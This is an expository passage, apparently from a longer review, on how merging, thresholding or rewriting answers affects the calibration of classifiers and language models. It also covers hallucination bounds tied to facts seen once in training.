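Merging can also change the reported answer. Suppose a model always gives "Boston" 0.36, "New York City" 0.33 and "NYC" 0.31. Its top answer is "Boston" before merging, but New York after merging, with 64% confidence. Confidence calibration before merging only requires "Boston" to be correct 36% of the time, so it doesn't guarantee that New York is correct 64% of the time.

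Merging does no harm in this case. If "Boston" is right 36% of the time, one of the other two strings is right the remaining 64%, which matches the merged forecast. But this holds only because there is no fourth answer. If the forecast is "Boston" 0.36, "New York City" 0.30, "NYC" 0.28 and "Philadelphia" 0.06, merging gives New York 58%, while its true frequency can be anything from zero to 64%.

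Merging can also lower accuracy. If the fourth answer, "Philadelphia", is right whenever "Boston" is wrong, the model's accuracy falls from 36% to zero when merging makes it report New York. Merging cannot lower a fully calibrated model's accuracy on average, because that accuracy equals the model's average confidence both before and after merging, and the most probable class always has at least as much probability as the most probable string.

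Whether confidence stays calibrated depends on which answers the normaliser merges. Resin and colleagues' forecaster always assigns probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to three answers whose true frequencies are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Its confidence is calibrated because its top answer has a probability of 40% and is right 40% of the time. If the last two answers are merged, they become the top answer, with a correct forecast of 60%. Merging the first two instead gives a forecast of 70% for an answer that is right 90% of the time, and merging the first and third gives 70% for an answer that is right 50% of the time.

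### Classwise calibration

Classwise calibration constrains the probability of every answer separately, so sums of these probabilities need not be calibrated. Gopalan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier whose only animal classes are "cat" and "dog". The probabilities of these two classes can each be calibrated while their sum, the natural forecast for "animal", is far from calibrated.

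A small example has four possible answers, "NYC", "New York City", "Boston" and "Chicago", and two equally common forecasts:

| Forecast | True frequencies | Merged forecast for New York | True frequency of New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Before merging, each answer is calibrated on its own. "NYC" always gets 0.3 and is right 40% of the time in one half of the cases and 20% in the other, which averages to 30%. "Chicago" always gets 0.2 and is right 10% of the time in the first half and 30% in the second. The other two answers have correct probabilities in each half. But after merging, New York is right 70% of the time when the forecast is 60%, and 40% of the time when the forecast is 50%.

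The errors for "NYC" cancel only because both kinds of case have the same forecast, 0.3, and are pooled together. Merging adds the forecast for "New York City", which is 0.3 in the first row and 0.2 in the second. The merged forecasts are 0.6 and 0.5, so the cases are no longer pooled and their errors no longer cancel.

These errors existed before the merger, when both whole forecasts were off by 0.1 in total variation distance. The merged forecasts are off by the same amount, consistent with the earlier result that merging cannot increase the average error measured this way. Other mergers hide the errors. For example, merging "NYC" with "Chicago" gives a forecast of 0.5 in both rows, which matches the true frequency.

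Merging classwise-calibrated answers always leaves the average forecast correct. Each answer's average forecast over all cases equals its overall frequency, so the same is true of any sum of answers. The forecasts for New York average 55%, and New York is right 55% of the time. A merged class can be forecast too high in some cases and too low in others, but these errors cancel on average.

This does not protect the confidence in the top class, because the top class varies from case to case. Resin and colleagues give an example with four equally common forecasts. The last two columns show what happens when a normaliser merges the first two answers:

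| Forecast | True frequencies | Merged forecast | Merged frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.5 |

This forecaster is classwise-calibrated, confidence-calibrated and top-label-calibrated. If the normaliser also merges the last two answers with each other, the top class always has a confidence of 60% but is right only half the time. Pairing the first answer with the third and the second with the fourth makes the forecaster underconfident, with a confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 65%. No way of dividing the four answers into two pairs gives calibrated forecasts.

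### Why three answers are not enough

Classwise calibration cannot fail in this way with only three answers. Dividing three answers into two groups always leaves one answer alone, and its probability p(y) determines that of the other two, so the pair is right with frequency

Pr(Y ≠ y | 1 − p(y)) = 1 − Pr(Y = y | p(y)) = 1 − p(y).

The same argument applies with more than three answers if the normaliser keeps one answer separate and merges all the rest. A classwise-calibrated model gives a calibrated forecast for "NYC" against "anything else". But with four answers, a normaliser can also merge them into two pairs, and classwise calibration doesn't guarantee that the forecast for those pairs is calibrated.

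Even when every merger gives calibrated forecasts, the whole forecasts can be wrong, as in the earlier example by Vaicenavicius and colleagues. Its six equally common forecasts are the six ways of giving 10%, 30% and 60% to three answers, so each answer gets each probability in two of them. The table shows how often the answer is right in those two cases:

| Answer | Forecast 10% | Forecast 30% | Forecast 60% |
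|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% and 0% | 20% and 40% | 70% and 50% |
| Second | 20% and 0% | 20% and 40% | 70% and 50% |
| Third | 10% and 10% | 30% and 30% | 60% and 60% |

Each pair averages to the forecast, so classwise calibration holds. The top answer always has 60%, so the last column shows that the forecaster is also confidence-calibrated and top-label-calibrated.

Errors that disappear when answers are merged can reappear when one answer is ruled out. Suppose the forecast is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and the true frequencies are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). If a program learns that the third answer is wrong and rescales the other two to sum to one, it gives the first answer a probability of 0.1/0.4, or 25%. But when the third answer is wrong, the first is right 0.2/0.4, or 50%, of the time.

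### Numerical answers and the probability integral transform

If the answer is a number, such as the length of a river, the forecast can be a continuous curve. Statisticians usually test such forecasts by checking where the true answers fall within them. Let F(y) be the probability that the forecast gives to all values up to y. The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the value of this function at the true answer:

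Z = F(Y).

If a forecast gives a 30% probability to lengths up to 800 km and the river is 800 km long, Z is 0.3. A continuous forecast is PIT-calibrated if Z is uniform between 0 and 1, meaning that Pr(Z ≤ u) = u for every u in that range. One true answer in ten then falls in the lowest tenth of its forecast, and the same holds for each other tenth. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) note in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that central prediction intervals then have the correct coverage, so the middle 80% of the forecast, for example, contains the true answer 80% of the time.

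The definition of PIT calibration needs an adjustment when the answers are whole numbers, because F then rises in jumps. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, choose Z at random within the jump at the true answer. They also prove that for yes-or-no outcomes, PIT calibration is the same as ordinary calibration of the probability.

Strictly monotone functions preserve PIT calibration for continuous forecasts. Converting kilometres to miles, for example, applies an increasing function g. The forecast gives g(Y) ≤ g(y) the same probability as Y ≤ y, so Z does not change. Converting a date of birth to an age applies a decreasing function, because later births mean lower ages. This turns Z into 1 − Z, which is uniform whenever Z is. Resin and colleagues prove that increasing functions preserve PIT calibration even without continuity, and that reversing the order of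 finitely many answers also preserves it.

A threshold is different because it merges all values on each side. The standard counterexample is the unfocused forecaster, which Gneiting and Ranjan use, as do Allen and colleagues. The true answer follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. The forecaster knows μ but reports an equal mixture of this distribution and a copy shifted by 1, up or down depending on a coin toss. Every forecast is therefore biased, but the forecaster is PIT-calibrated.

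To see why, set μ to 0 and let Φ(x) be the true probability of an answer up to x. For any u, let a be the point where the upward-biased forecast reaches probability u, so that

½Φ(a) + ½Φ(a − 1) = u.

The downward-biased forecast's value at a − 1 is ½Φ(a − 1) + ½Φ(a), which is also u. So Z is at most u when the forecast is biased upward and the answer is at most a, or when the forecast is biased downward and the answer is at most a − 1. The two biases are equally likely, so this happens with probability ½Φ(a) + ½Φ(a − 1), which equals u. The same argument works for any other μ.

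Suppose a program turns the number into "above 1" or "not above 1", with μ still 0. The true probability of "above 1" is 15.9%, but the upward-biased forecast gives it 32.9% and the downward-biased forecast gives it 9.1%. Neither is calibrated. Their average of 21.0% is also too high, so the opposite biases that cancel in the PIT don't cancel at this threshold.

Forecasts of small whole numbers can fail in the same way. In an example by Gneiting and Ranjan, the answer is 0, 1 or 2, and the forecaster gives two forecasts equally often. When the forecast is (1/2, 1/2, 0), the true frequencies are (3/4, 1/4, 0). When it is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), they are (1/4, 3/8, 3/8). This forecaster is PIT-calibrated. Thresholding at 1 preserves calibration, because "at least 1" always gets 50% and is right half the time. But thresholding at 2 breaks it, because "at least 2" is right 37.5% of the time when its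 forecast is 25%.

A user who intends to apply thresholds can require calibration at each of them, which statisticians call threshold calibration:

Pr(Y ≤ t | F(t)) = F(t), for every number t.

But threshold calibration still does not cover other mergers. Resin and colleagues describe a threshold-calibrated forecaster for the answers 1, 2 and 3 that sometimes gives 2 a probability of 50%, even though 2 is correct only 20% of those times. Its forecasts are calibrated for every question of the form "is it at most t?" but not for "is it exactly 2?" Converting years to decades has the same problem, since most decades have years on both sides.

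### Calibration for every subset

Thresholds depend on the order of the answers, and cities have no natural order. Resin and colleagues therefore also consider threshold calibration under every possible order. Any set of answers comes first in some order, so this amounts to calibration for every subset. If T is a set of answers and p(T) is the sum of their probabilities, the requirement is

Pr(Y ∈ T | p(T)) = p(T), for every set T.

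This is exactly the condition needed when answers are merged into two groups, T and the remaining answers, because the probability of one group determines that of the other. The merged forecast is then fully calibrated, so its confidence is calibrated too.

With three or more groups, subset calibration guarantees only that the merged forecast is classwise-calibrated, so its confidence in the top group can still be miscalibrated. The forecaster in the earlier 40-case example by Silva Filho and colleagues has miscalibrated confidence, even though Resin and colleagues list it as calibrated for every subset.

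Ten answers can be divided into two groups in 511 ways, and twenty answers in 524,287 ways, so testing each division separately soon becomes impractical. Gopalan and colleagues look for a version that an algorithm can check without listing them all. For a set T, they consider the quantity

E[(1{Y ∈ T} − p(T)) × φ(p(T))],

where 1{Y ∈ T} is 1 if the true answer is in T and 0 otherwise. The function φ takes values between −1 and 1 and determines how much weight each forecast gets. For example, a φ that jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.7 selects the cases where the forecast for T is at least 70%. The calibration error is the largest value that any permitted φ and any T can produce.

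Allowing jumps makes the problem computationally hard. Subset smooth calibration instead permits only functions whose values at two forecasts differ by no more than the forecasts do. This condition is much more lenient, as the four-city example with two forecasts shows. For New York, the forecast of 0.6 is too low by 0.1 and the forecast of 0.5 is too high by 0.1. A smooth φ can differ by at most 0.1 between them, so the error for New York is ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, although the average gap between forecast and frequency is 0.1.

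The small number makes sense as a measure of how far the forecasts must move to become calibrated. A forecaster who always gave New York 55% would be perfectly calibrated, and both actual forecasts are within 0.05 of that. For each merger, smooth calibration guarantees that the merged forecast is close to some calibrated forecast, which is not enough for a user who needs events forecast at 60% to happen exactly 60% of the time.

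Projected smooth calibration is somewhat stronger. It replaces membership in T with a weight between −1 and 1 for each answer, applies φ to the weighted sum of the probabilities, and allows a different φ and different weights for each answer's error. A model that satisfies it within some tolerance also satisfies subset smooth calibration within that tolerance. The table compares the costs of checking these properties for k possible answers and a tolerance α, according to Gopalan and colleagues:

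| Kind of calibration | Forecast after a merger into two groups | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Classwise | May be miscalibrated | Polynomial in k |
| Decision calibration, which allows jumps | Approximately calibrated above any cutoff | Polynomially many examples, but probably no polynomial-time algorithm |
| Projected smooth | Close to a calibrated forecast | k^O(1/α) examples and steps |
| Full | Calibrated | At least (c/α)^((k−1)/2) examples, for some constant c |

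*Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) attributes the exponential number of cases needed for direct checks of full calibration to the number of bins. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 possible forecasts over two answers, 66 over three and 92,378 over ten, and a direct check needs enough cases of each forecast to estimate a frequency.

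Gopalan and colleagues prove that no test can avoid this growth. They take an exponentially large collection of forecasts that are all far apart and compare two cases. In the first, the true answer is a fresh random draw from the forecast each time, so the model is fully calibrated. In the second, each forecast has a single fixed answer, drawn once at random from that forecast, so the model is badly miscalibrated. A test can't distinguish the two cases until some forecast appears twice. As in the birthday paradox, a repeat becomes likely only when the number of samples reaches roughly the square root of the number of forecasts, which is still exponential in k.

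This lower bound applies to the distance between a model's forecasts and the nearest fully calibrated ones, and another measure of error can require fewer samples. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (2025) defines a family of errors that lies between a measure requiring exponentially many samples and one requiring polynomially many.

Projected smooth calibration also requires far more resources when the tolerance α is small, since halving α doubles the exponent in the bound k^O(1/α). Gopalan and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can run in time polynomial in both k and 1/α. If only sets of at most m answers matter, the number of examples falls to about k × m^O(1/α). This is still too many when k counts strings, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^15 possible three-token answers.

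Someone who already knows the normaliser can avoid most of this difficulty by testing only the merged classes. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) proposes utility calibration, which allows such a test. Its error is the largest discrepancy between the benefit a user expects from a forecast and the benefit the user gets, over any range of expected benefits, weighted by how often forecasts fall in that range. If the benefit is 1 when the answer belongs to a chosen class and 0 otherwise, the expected benefit is the merged probability. For New York in the four-city example, the error is 0.05, because the forecast of 60% is off by 0.1 in half of the cases. This result applies only to the class tested. The same model has an error of zero for a normaliser that merges "NYC" with "Chicago".

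## Does a calibrated text generator stay calibrated over the facts it states?

A generator can be perfectly calibrated over the texts it writes and still be miscalibrated over the claims in those texts, even if a fixed function extracts every claim without mistakes. The kinds of calibration discussed so far compare a forecast with the right answer to a question. A model that writes without a question has no right answer, so in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) compare its output with the distribution its training data came from.

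### Calibration against a source

Let p(y) now stand for the probability that the source produces an item y, and g(y) for the probability that the generator does. The generator is calibrated to the source if, among the items it produces with probability z, the average probability under the source is also z:

average of p(y) over all items y with g(y) = z is z, for every z that occurs.

Formally, the generator g is calibrated to the source distribution p if the items can be divided into blocks so that each g(y) equals the average of p over the block containing y. For example, suppose the source produces four items with probabilities (0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1). A generator with probabilities (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) is calibrated, because 0.3 is the average of the first two source probabilities and 0.2 is the average of the last two.

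A generator that copies the source exactly is calibrated, because each item can be its own block. A generator that produces every item equally often is also calibrated, because all the items can form one block.

When there is no question to condition on, the generator has only one forecast, g, so full calibration would require g = p. Kalai and Vempala's condition is weaker because errors can cancel among items to which the generator assigns the same probability. In the example, the generator produces the first item too rarely and the second too often, by 0.2 each. The theorem that full calibration survives any fixed function therefore applies to an exact copy of the source, but not to every generator that meets Kalai and Vempala's condition.

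To measure miscalibration, put all items with the same g(y) into one block and compare the total probability of each block:

Mis(g, p) = ½ × sum of |p(B) − g(B)| over all blocks B.

This equals the total variation distance between g and the block-averaged p. When few items have exactly the same probability, Kalai and Vempala group items into b bins of neighbouring probabilities, each holding roughly an equal share of the generator's output, and take the total variation distance between g and the bin-averaged p. With one bin, this is the distance from g to the uniform distribution, so even an exact copy of the source gets a positive score unless the source is uniform. A score of zero therefore implies calibration, but the converse fails, contrary to their remark that the binned measure is zero exactly when g is calibrated.

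### From documents to claims

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post about who ate what, when, where and why. The same lunch can be described in many ways, so they use a function that maps each document to the single claim it contains, or to an empty claim if it contains none. They call these claims factoids, whether true or false. The function is a normaliser, and its pushforward gives the probability of each factoid under the source and under the generator. They define calibration only after this step.

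We can infer little about the facts a model states from its calibration over small pieces of text. For example, trigram models, which generate each word based on the previous two, are naturally calibrated over words but produce mostly gibberish.

The order of the two steps affects the result. Suppose the four items in the example are documents, and documents 1 and 3 state the same claim:

| Item | Source | Generator |
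|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Document 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Document 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Document 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Claim in documents 1 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The generator's miscalibration is zero over documents but not over claims. The three claims have probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) under the source and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under the generator. Because the generator gives each claim a different probability, each is alone in its block and no errors cancel. Miscalibration over claims is therefore ½ × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.3.

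The generator produced document 1 too rarely by 0.2 and document 3 by 0.1. Documents 2 and 4 had offset these errors, but merging documents 1 and 3 adds their shortfalls to make 0.3 and moves the result to its own probability level, where nothing offsets it. Errors that had cancelled reappear in much the same way when a normaliser merges answers under classwise calibration.

### When merging is safe

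A one-to-one function preserves calibration because it only renames the items. Merging items also preserves calibration if it combines only whole blocks, where a block contains all items with the same g. Calibration makes the total probability of each block the same under g and p, so a claim made up of whole blocks also has the same probability under both. Unmerged blocks keep their correct averages. In the example, merging documents 1 and 2 gives a claim with probability 0.6 under both distributions, and documents 3 and 4 still average 0.2.

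A function can also split a block into groups of equal size and merge each group. If a block contains six documents, each with g = 0.05, and three claims have two wordings each among them, each claim has probability 0.10 under g. The block's total probability under the source is 0.30, so the three claims also average 0.10 under the source. The argument fails if one claim has four of the wordings and another has two. Ordinary language is unlikely to meet any of these conditions, since some facts have many more wordings than others and some wordings are much more common than others.

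A more general guarantee uses the total variation distance between generator and source over documents. Neither merging nor averaging within blocks can increase this distance, so the unbinned miscalibration over claims is at most the distance over documents, whatever the function merges. Both are 0.3 in the four-document example. But a small distance means that the generator nearly reproduces the source, which is a much stronger condition than calibration.

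### The hallucination bound

Kalai and Vempala use calibration over claims to prove a lower bound on hallucination, which here means stating a false claim. They assume that the training data consist of n independent documents from the source and contain no falsehoods. With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ MF − Mis(g, p) − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

The example in the table has a million training documents, a million false claims for every true one, and δ = 0.01:

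| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MF | Number of claims that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n | 0.30 |
| Mis(g, p) | Miscalibration over claims, which may be binned | 0 |
| 3e^(−s)/δ | Allowance for unseen claims that happen to be true, where e^(−s) is an upper limit on the ratio of true to false claims | 0.0003 |
| √(6 ln(6/δ)/n) | Allowance for sampling error | 0.0062 |

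In this case, the generator states a falsehood at least 29% of the time. If its miscalibration over claims were 0.2 instead of zero, the guaranteed minimum would be about 9%.

The proof first estimates how often the source will state a claim missing from the training data. This Good–Turing estimate is the share of claims seen exactly once, called the monofact rate. A calibrated generator must then give unseen claims nearly as much probability as the source does. Averaging within blocks can move only a little of this probability to seen claims, because there are so few seen claims. The generator cannot distinguish true unseen claims from false ones, and nearly all of them are false, so most of the probability it gives them goes to falsehoods.

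The last two steps require what Kalai and Vempala call regularity, which means that, given the training data, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability under the source. This may be reasonable for claims about what strangers ate for lunch, but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn rules that separate true statements from false ones. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version for claims that are only roughly alike, with a larger allowance for true claims.

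Miscalibration over documents cannot replace miscalibration over claims in the lower bound on the falsehood rate. Suppose claims absent from the training data make up 30% of what the source states, and a generator picks uniformly from all possible documents, which makes it perfectly calibrated over documents. Suppose also that 99% of these documents restate claims from the training data, because each of those claims can be worded in far more ways than any other claim. The generator then states a falsehood at most 1% of the time, but using its document miscalibration of zero in the bound would wrongly imply a rate close to 30%. Its miscalibration over claims is at least 0.29, because it assigns 99% probability to claims seen in training while the source assigns them 70%. Using this value makes the lower bound at most about 1%.

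Kalai and Vempala show that the bound cannot be improved much in general. They construct a generator that divides a total probability equal to the monofact rate evenly among unseen claims, and the remaining probability evenly among seen ones. It is nearly calibrated over claims, and its hallucination rate is at most the monofact rate. It also always writes each claim in the same words. If the source uses other wordings 90% of the time, this generator's miscalibration over documents is at least 0.9, so calibration over claims does not require calibration over documents either.

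They acknowledge that miscalibration over claims may be intractable to measure because each fact can be worded in so many ways, and suggest that experiments may be easier on synthetic data with one standard description per fact.

### Experiments on facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data with a known source. Their simplest facts were lists of an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year from the film database IMDb. They repeated each fact a random number of times, drawn from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution whose shape controlled the monofact rate, and sampled 10,000 training examples from the result. They trained bigram models, which choose each entry based only on the previous one and so can attach the wrong director to a film.

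The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0% to about 50%, as the monofact rate went from 0% to 100%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the hallucination rate could stay well below the monofact rate without violating the bound.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately increased miscalibration while holding the monofact rate fixed. In a training set of 5,000 facts, giving extra weight to 312 of them halved hallucination in some cases. Giving extra weight to every fact had no effect, because rescaling returned the probabilities to their original values.

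They also fine-tuned four small, older language models (two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2) on 10,000 synthetic biographies, which had seven attributes each and were written from four templates. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. For the smaller T5 model at a monofact rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training reduced hallucination by roughly 40% but increased miscalibration. Accuracy at completing prompts about the biographies stayed about the same, although ordinary training would have kept improving it.

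Repeating examples late in training reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models, which improved by 8–10% when the repetition came early. The bound allows such differences because greater miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate it guarantees but doesn't force the actual rate to fall. These experiments support the link between rare facts and hallucination, but they are a poor test of whether a model calibrated over documents is also calibrated over the claims in them, because each film fact had only one wording and the biographies varied only among a few templates.

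Because the source is usually unknown, Miao and Kearns also propose a bound that replaces miscalibration with a comparison between the generator's probabilities and the frequencies in its training data. As stated, this bound fails for a generator that recites random training examples. The generator matches the training frequencies exactly, so the bound would be close to the monofact rate, but the generator never states a falsehood. For the bound to hold, the frequencies would have to come from a fresh sample of the source.

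The reciting generator avoids falsehoods because it only repeats statements from its training data. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that this is essentially the only way to avoid them in Kalai and Vempala's setting. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it assigns to statements outside its training data. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and very few are true, most of this probability very likely falls on falsehoods, whether or not the model is calibrated. Calibration leads to hallucination because it forces the model to produce unseen statements.

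Das and Srivastava drop the distinction between documents and claims. This does not affect their proofs, but it matters when counting strings, because a new wording of a known fact is far more likely to be true than an arbitrary new sentence. Every new claim requires a new string, but many new strings repeat old claims, so the share of new strings is only an upper limit on the share of new claims.

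In one experiment, Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new strings closely tracked the share of outputs that a human and four language models judged not to be reviews. Judging whether an output is a review does not test whether reworded facts are true, and Das and Srivastava consider it unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

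### A weaker calibration condition

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, replaced calibration at every probability level with a condition at a single threshold. Let V be the set of valid items and E the set of errors, with |V| and |E| their sizes. Let A be the set of items to which the generator gives a probability above 1/|E|. The new calibration term is

gap = |g(A) − p(A)|.

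The new bound is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − gap.

The misclassification rate measures how well the generator's probabilities separate valid items from errors. The test set is an even mix of items from the source and random errors, and the classifier labels an item valid if it belongs to A. Under the bound, producing only valid text is therefore at least as hard as recognizing it.

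The gap is never larger than the unbinned miscalibration, because A consists of whole blocks of items with equal g. Assuming a small gap is also easier to justify, because Kalai and colleagues show that the gap equals the size of the slope of the usual pretraining loss as the probabilities in A are rescaled. If the gap were not zero, some rescaling would reduce the loss, so training should make the gap small. As evidence that pretrained models are calibrated, they reproduce a plot of GPT-4's calibration before reinforcement learning. The plot covers multiple-choice questions, so it does not measure calibration over freely written claims.

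Merging can break this weaker condition too. If we add three false items to the four-document example, each with probability zero under both distributions, the threshold is 1/3. No document has a probability above 1/3 under the generator, so the gap is zero. After documents 1 and 3 merge, their claim has probability 0.5 under the generator and 0.8 under the source, so the gap is 0.3.

The new bound holds for documents if one measures every term on documents, but wordings then affect the other terms. For the generator that picks uniformly from all documents, |V|/|E| is at least 99, so the bound guarantees nothing.

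For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound similar to the earlier one that also accounts for prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". The error rate is at least the share of training examples whose prompt appears exactly once with a real answer, minus the gap and small correction terms. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, likewise conclude that facts without repeated support in the training data cause unavoidable errors, whereas recurring regularities such as grammar do not.

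The 2025 theorem on arbitrary facts assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, which a prompt can enforce, for example by asking for a birthday as day and month in digits. Each claim then corresponds to exactly one answer, so no answers need to be merged. Kalai and colleagues expect even more hallucination when facts have several wordings, but the theorem does not cover that case.

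## Which rewrites make an answer's confidence wrong?

Software often rewrites an answer without updating its confidence. The theorems about merging don't apply to these rewrites, because the software doesn't add up the probabilities of different wordings. The effect on calibration depends on how often the rewrite turns a true answer false or a false answer true. Most experiments on such rewrites measured accuracy or changes of meaning, not calibration, but a simple rule connects those measurements to calibration.

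### The accounting rule

Take all the answers with a calibrated confidence c, so that a share c of them is true. After the rewrite, the true answers are those that stayed true plus those that used to be false. The new share is therefore

share true afterwards = c + share turned from false to true − share turned from true to false.

Suppose 100 answers each have a calibrated confidence of 0.8, so 80 are true. A rewrite makes 12 false answers true and 2 true answers false. That leaves 90 true answers, so the old confidence is ten percentage points too low. If the rewrite had instead made five false answers true and five true answers false, 80 would still be true and the confidence would still be calibrated, even though ten answers had changed.

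The two flows have to balance at every confidence level, which is unlikely to happen by chance. For example, suppose a program corrects 40% of false answers and spoils 10% of true ones, whatever their confidence:

| Old confidence | False to true, per 100 answers | True to false, per 100 answers | True afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 65 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 9 | 85 |

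The old confidence is right only at 0.8. In general, if a program corrects a share a of false answers and makes a share b of true ones false, the corrections and new errors cancel out only at confidence c = a/(a + b). Someone who knew both rates could replace c with (1 − b)c + a(1 − c), but estimating them requires labelled examples of rewritten answers, and the rates may differ between confidence levels.

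The rule also limits how much a rewrite can hurt calibration. A rewrite that changes whether 3% of answers are correct can add at most 0.03 to the average gap between confidence and accuracy, because the difference between the two flows is never larger than their sum. If the original confidence was wrong, the rule still holds with the actual accuracy in place of c. A rewrite can then improve calibration by accident. For example, if answers with a confidence of 0.8 were right only 70% of the time, correcting 10 of every 100 would raise their accuracy to match.

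For some rewrites, logic determines the direction of the error. This table starts from claims with a calibrated confidence of 0.8:

| Rewrite | Example | Share true afterwards | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase | "Einstein was born in Ulm" to "Ulm was Einstein's birthplace" | 80% | c |
| Negation | "was born in Ulm" to "was not born in Ulm" | 20% | 1 − c |
| Less specific | "14 March 1879" to "1879" | 80–100% | Not determined by c |
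| More specific | "1879" to "14 March 1879" | 0–80% | Not determined by c |
| Joining two claims | "A" and "B" to "A and B" | 60–80% | c² if the claims are independent |
| Splitting a claim | "A and B" to "A" and "B" | 80–100% for each part | Not determined by c |
| Deleting claims by confidence alone | Dropping everything below 0.7 | 80% | c |
| Deleting claims on other grounds | Dropping what a fact-checker rejects | 0–100% | Not determined by c |

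Rounding, translating and summarising can each belong to several of these rows, depending on the sentence.

### Paraphrase and negation

A faithful paraphrase doesn't change whether an answer is true, so the original confidence stays right. The confidence can become wrong if the paraphrase is unfaithful, or if software computes a new confidence score from the new wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied the second case in *Guarding the Meaning*, using guard models, which estimate the probability that a chatbot's response is safe. One guard model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41, so with a cutoff of 0.5 it classed the second refusal as unsafe.

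Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model paraphrase a set of responses and discard any paraphrase that changed the meaning. For each of six guard models, they then counted how often at least one paraphrase of a response reversed the model's verdict. The verdict was reversed for fewer than 1% of responses with an original safety score of at least 0.75. Depending on the guard model, it was reversed for 36% to 75% of responses that scored 0.25 or less, and for 24% to 83% of those that scored in between.

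Some of these flips may reflect real changes of meaning. Only 64% of the human-rated sentence pairs that the filter accepted were similar enough to meet the working threshold. A hand-checked set of refusals avoids this problem. In that set, "I'm not authorized to respond to that kind of question." averaged 0.996 from one guard model, but for at least one prompt its score differed from the original refusal's by 0.79.

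Flip rates measure inconsistency, not miscalibration. Pinneri and Louizos measured calibration error on a separate benchmark with human safety labels, not on the paraphrases. After they trained the six guard models to give paraphrases similar scores, the error fell in four of them, including the larger LLaMA Guard model, where it went from 0.256 to 0.183. It rose in the two Granite Guardian models, from 0.047 to 0.089 and from 0.087 to 0.127. These increases count against a general rule that greater consistency brings better calibration, though Pinneri and Louizos see a deep connection between the two. A classifier can be perfectly consistent and still give every paraphrase the same wrong probability.

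Negating a claim reverses its truth value. If "Einstein was born in Ulm" has a calibrated confidence of 0.8, the right confidence for "Einstein was not born in Ulm" is 0.2, so keeping the old number would be 60 points too high. Replacing the original confidence c with 1 − c is exact when exactly one of the two statements must be true. For "all the bridges survived" and "none of the bridges survived", 1 − c is only an upper limit, because both statements are false if only some survived. Software can also negate a claim by accident, for instance by dropping "not" when it shortens a sentence.

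### Less specific and more specific answers

Shortening "14 March 1879" to "1879" can make a false answer true but never a true answer false, so a confidence that was calibrated for the full date is now either right or too low. Suppose 100 dates each have a confidence of 0.8, and 20 of them are wrong. If 15 of those 20 have the right year, 95 of the shortened answers are true, and the displayed confidence is 15 points too low. Correcting it takes more than the original 0.8, because one has to add up the probabilities that the forecast gives to all the dates in 1879.

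The effect can be large. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, asked four models when and where prominent people were born and died. As a baseline, they shortened each model's dates to one fixed level of detail:

| Model | Dates shortened to | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Century | 13.8% | 87.1% |
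| Ministral 3 3B | Year | 38.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Year | 61.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Year | 50.0% | 83.3% |

These figures are accuracies, and Ellinger and Groh did not test whether any confidence stayed calibrated. But by the accounting rule, if Ministral's confidences in its original dates had averaged 38.4%, matching its accuracy, keeping them after the shortening would have made them 36 points too low on average. Grading may explain part of the gain, because Ellinger and Groh counted an answer as wrong if it was more detailed than the reference. For example, if only the year of an ancient figure's birth is on record, a full date would have become correct when shortened to the year.

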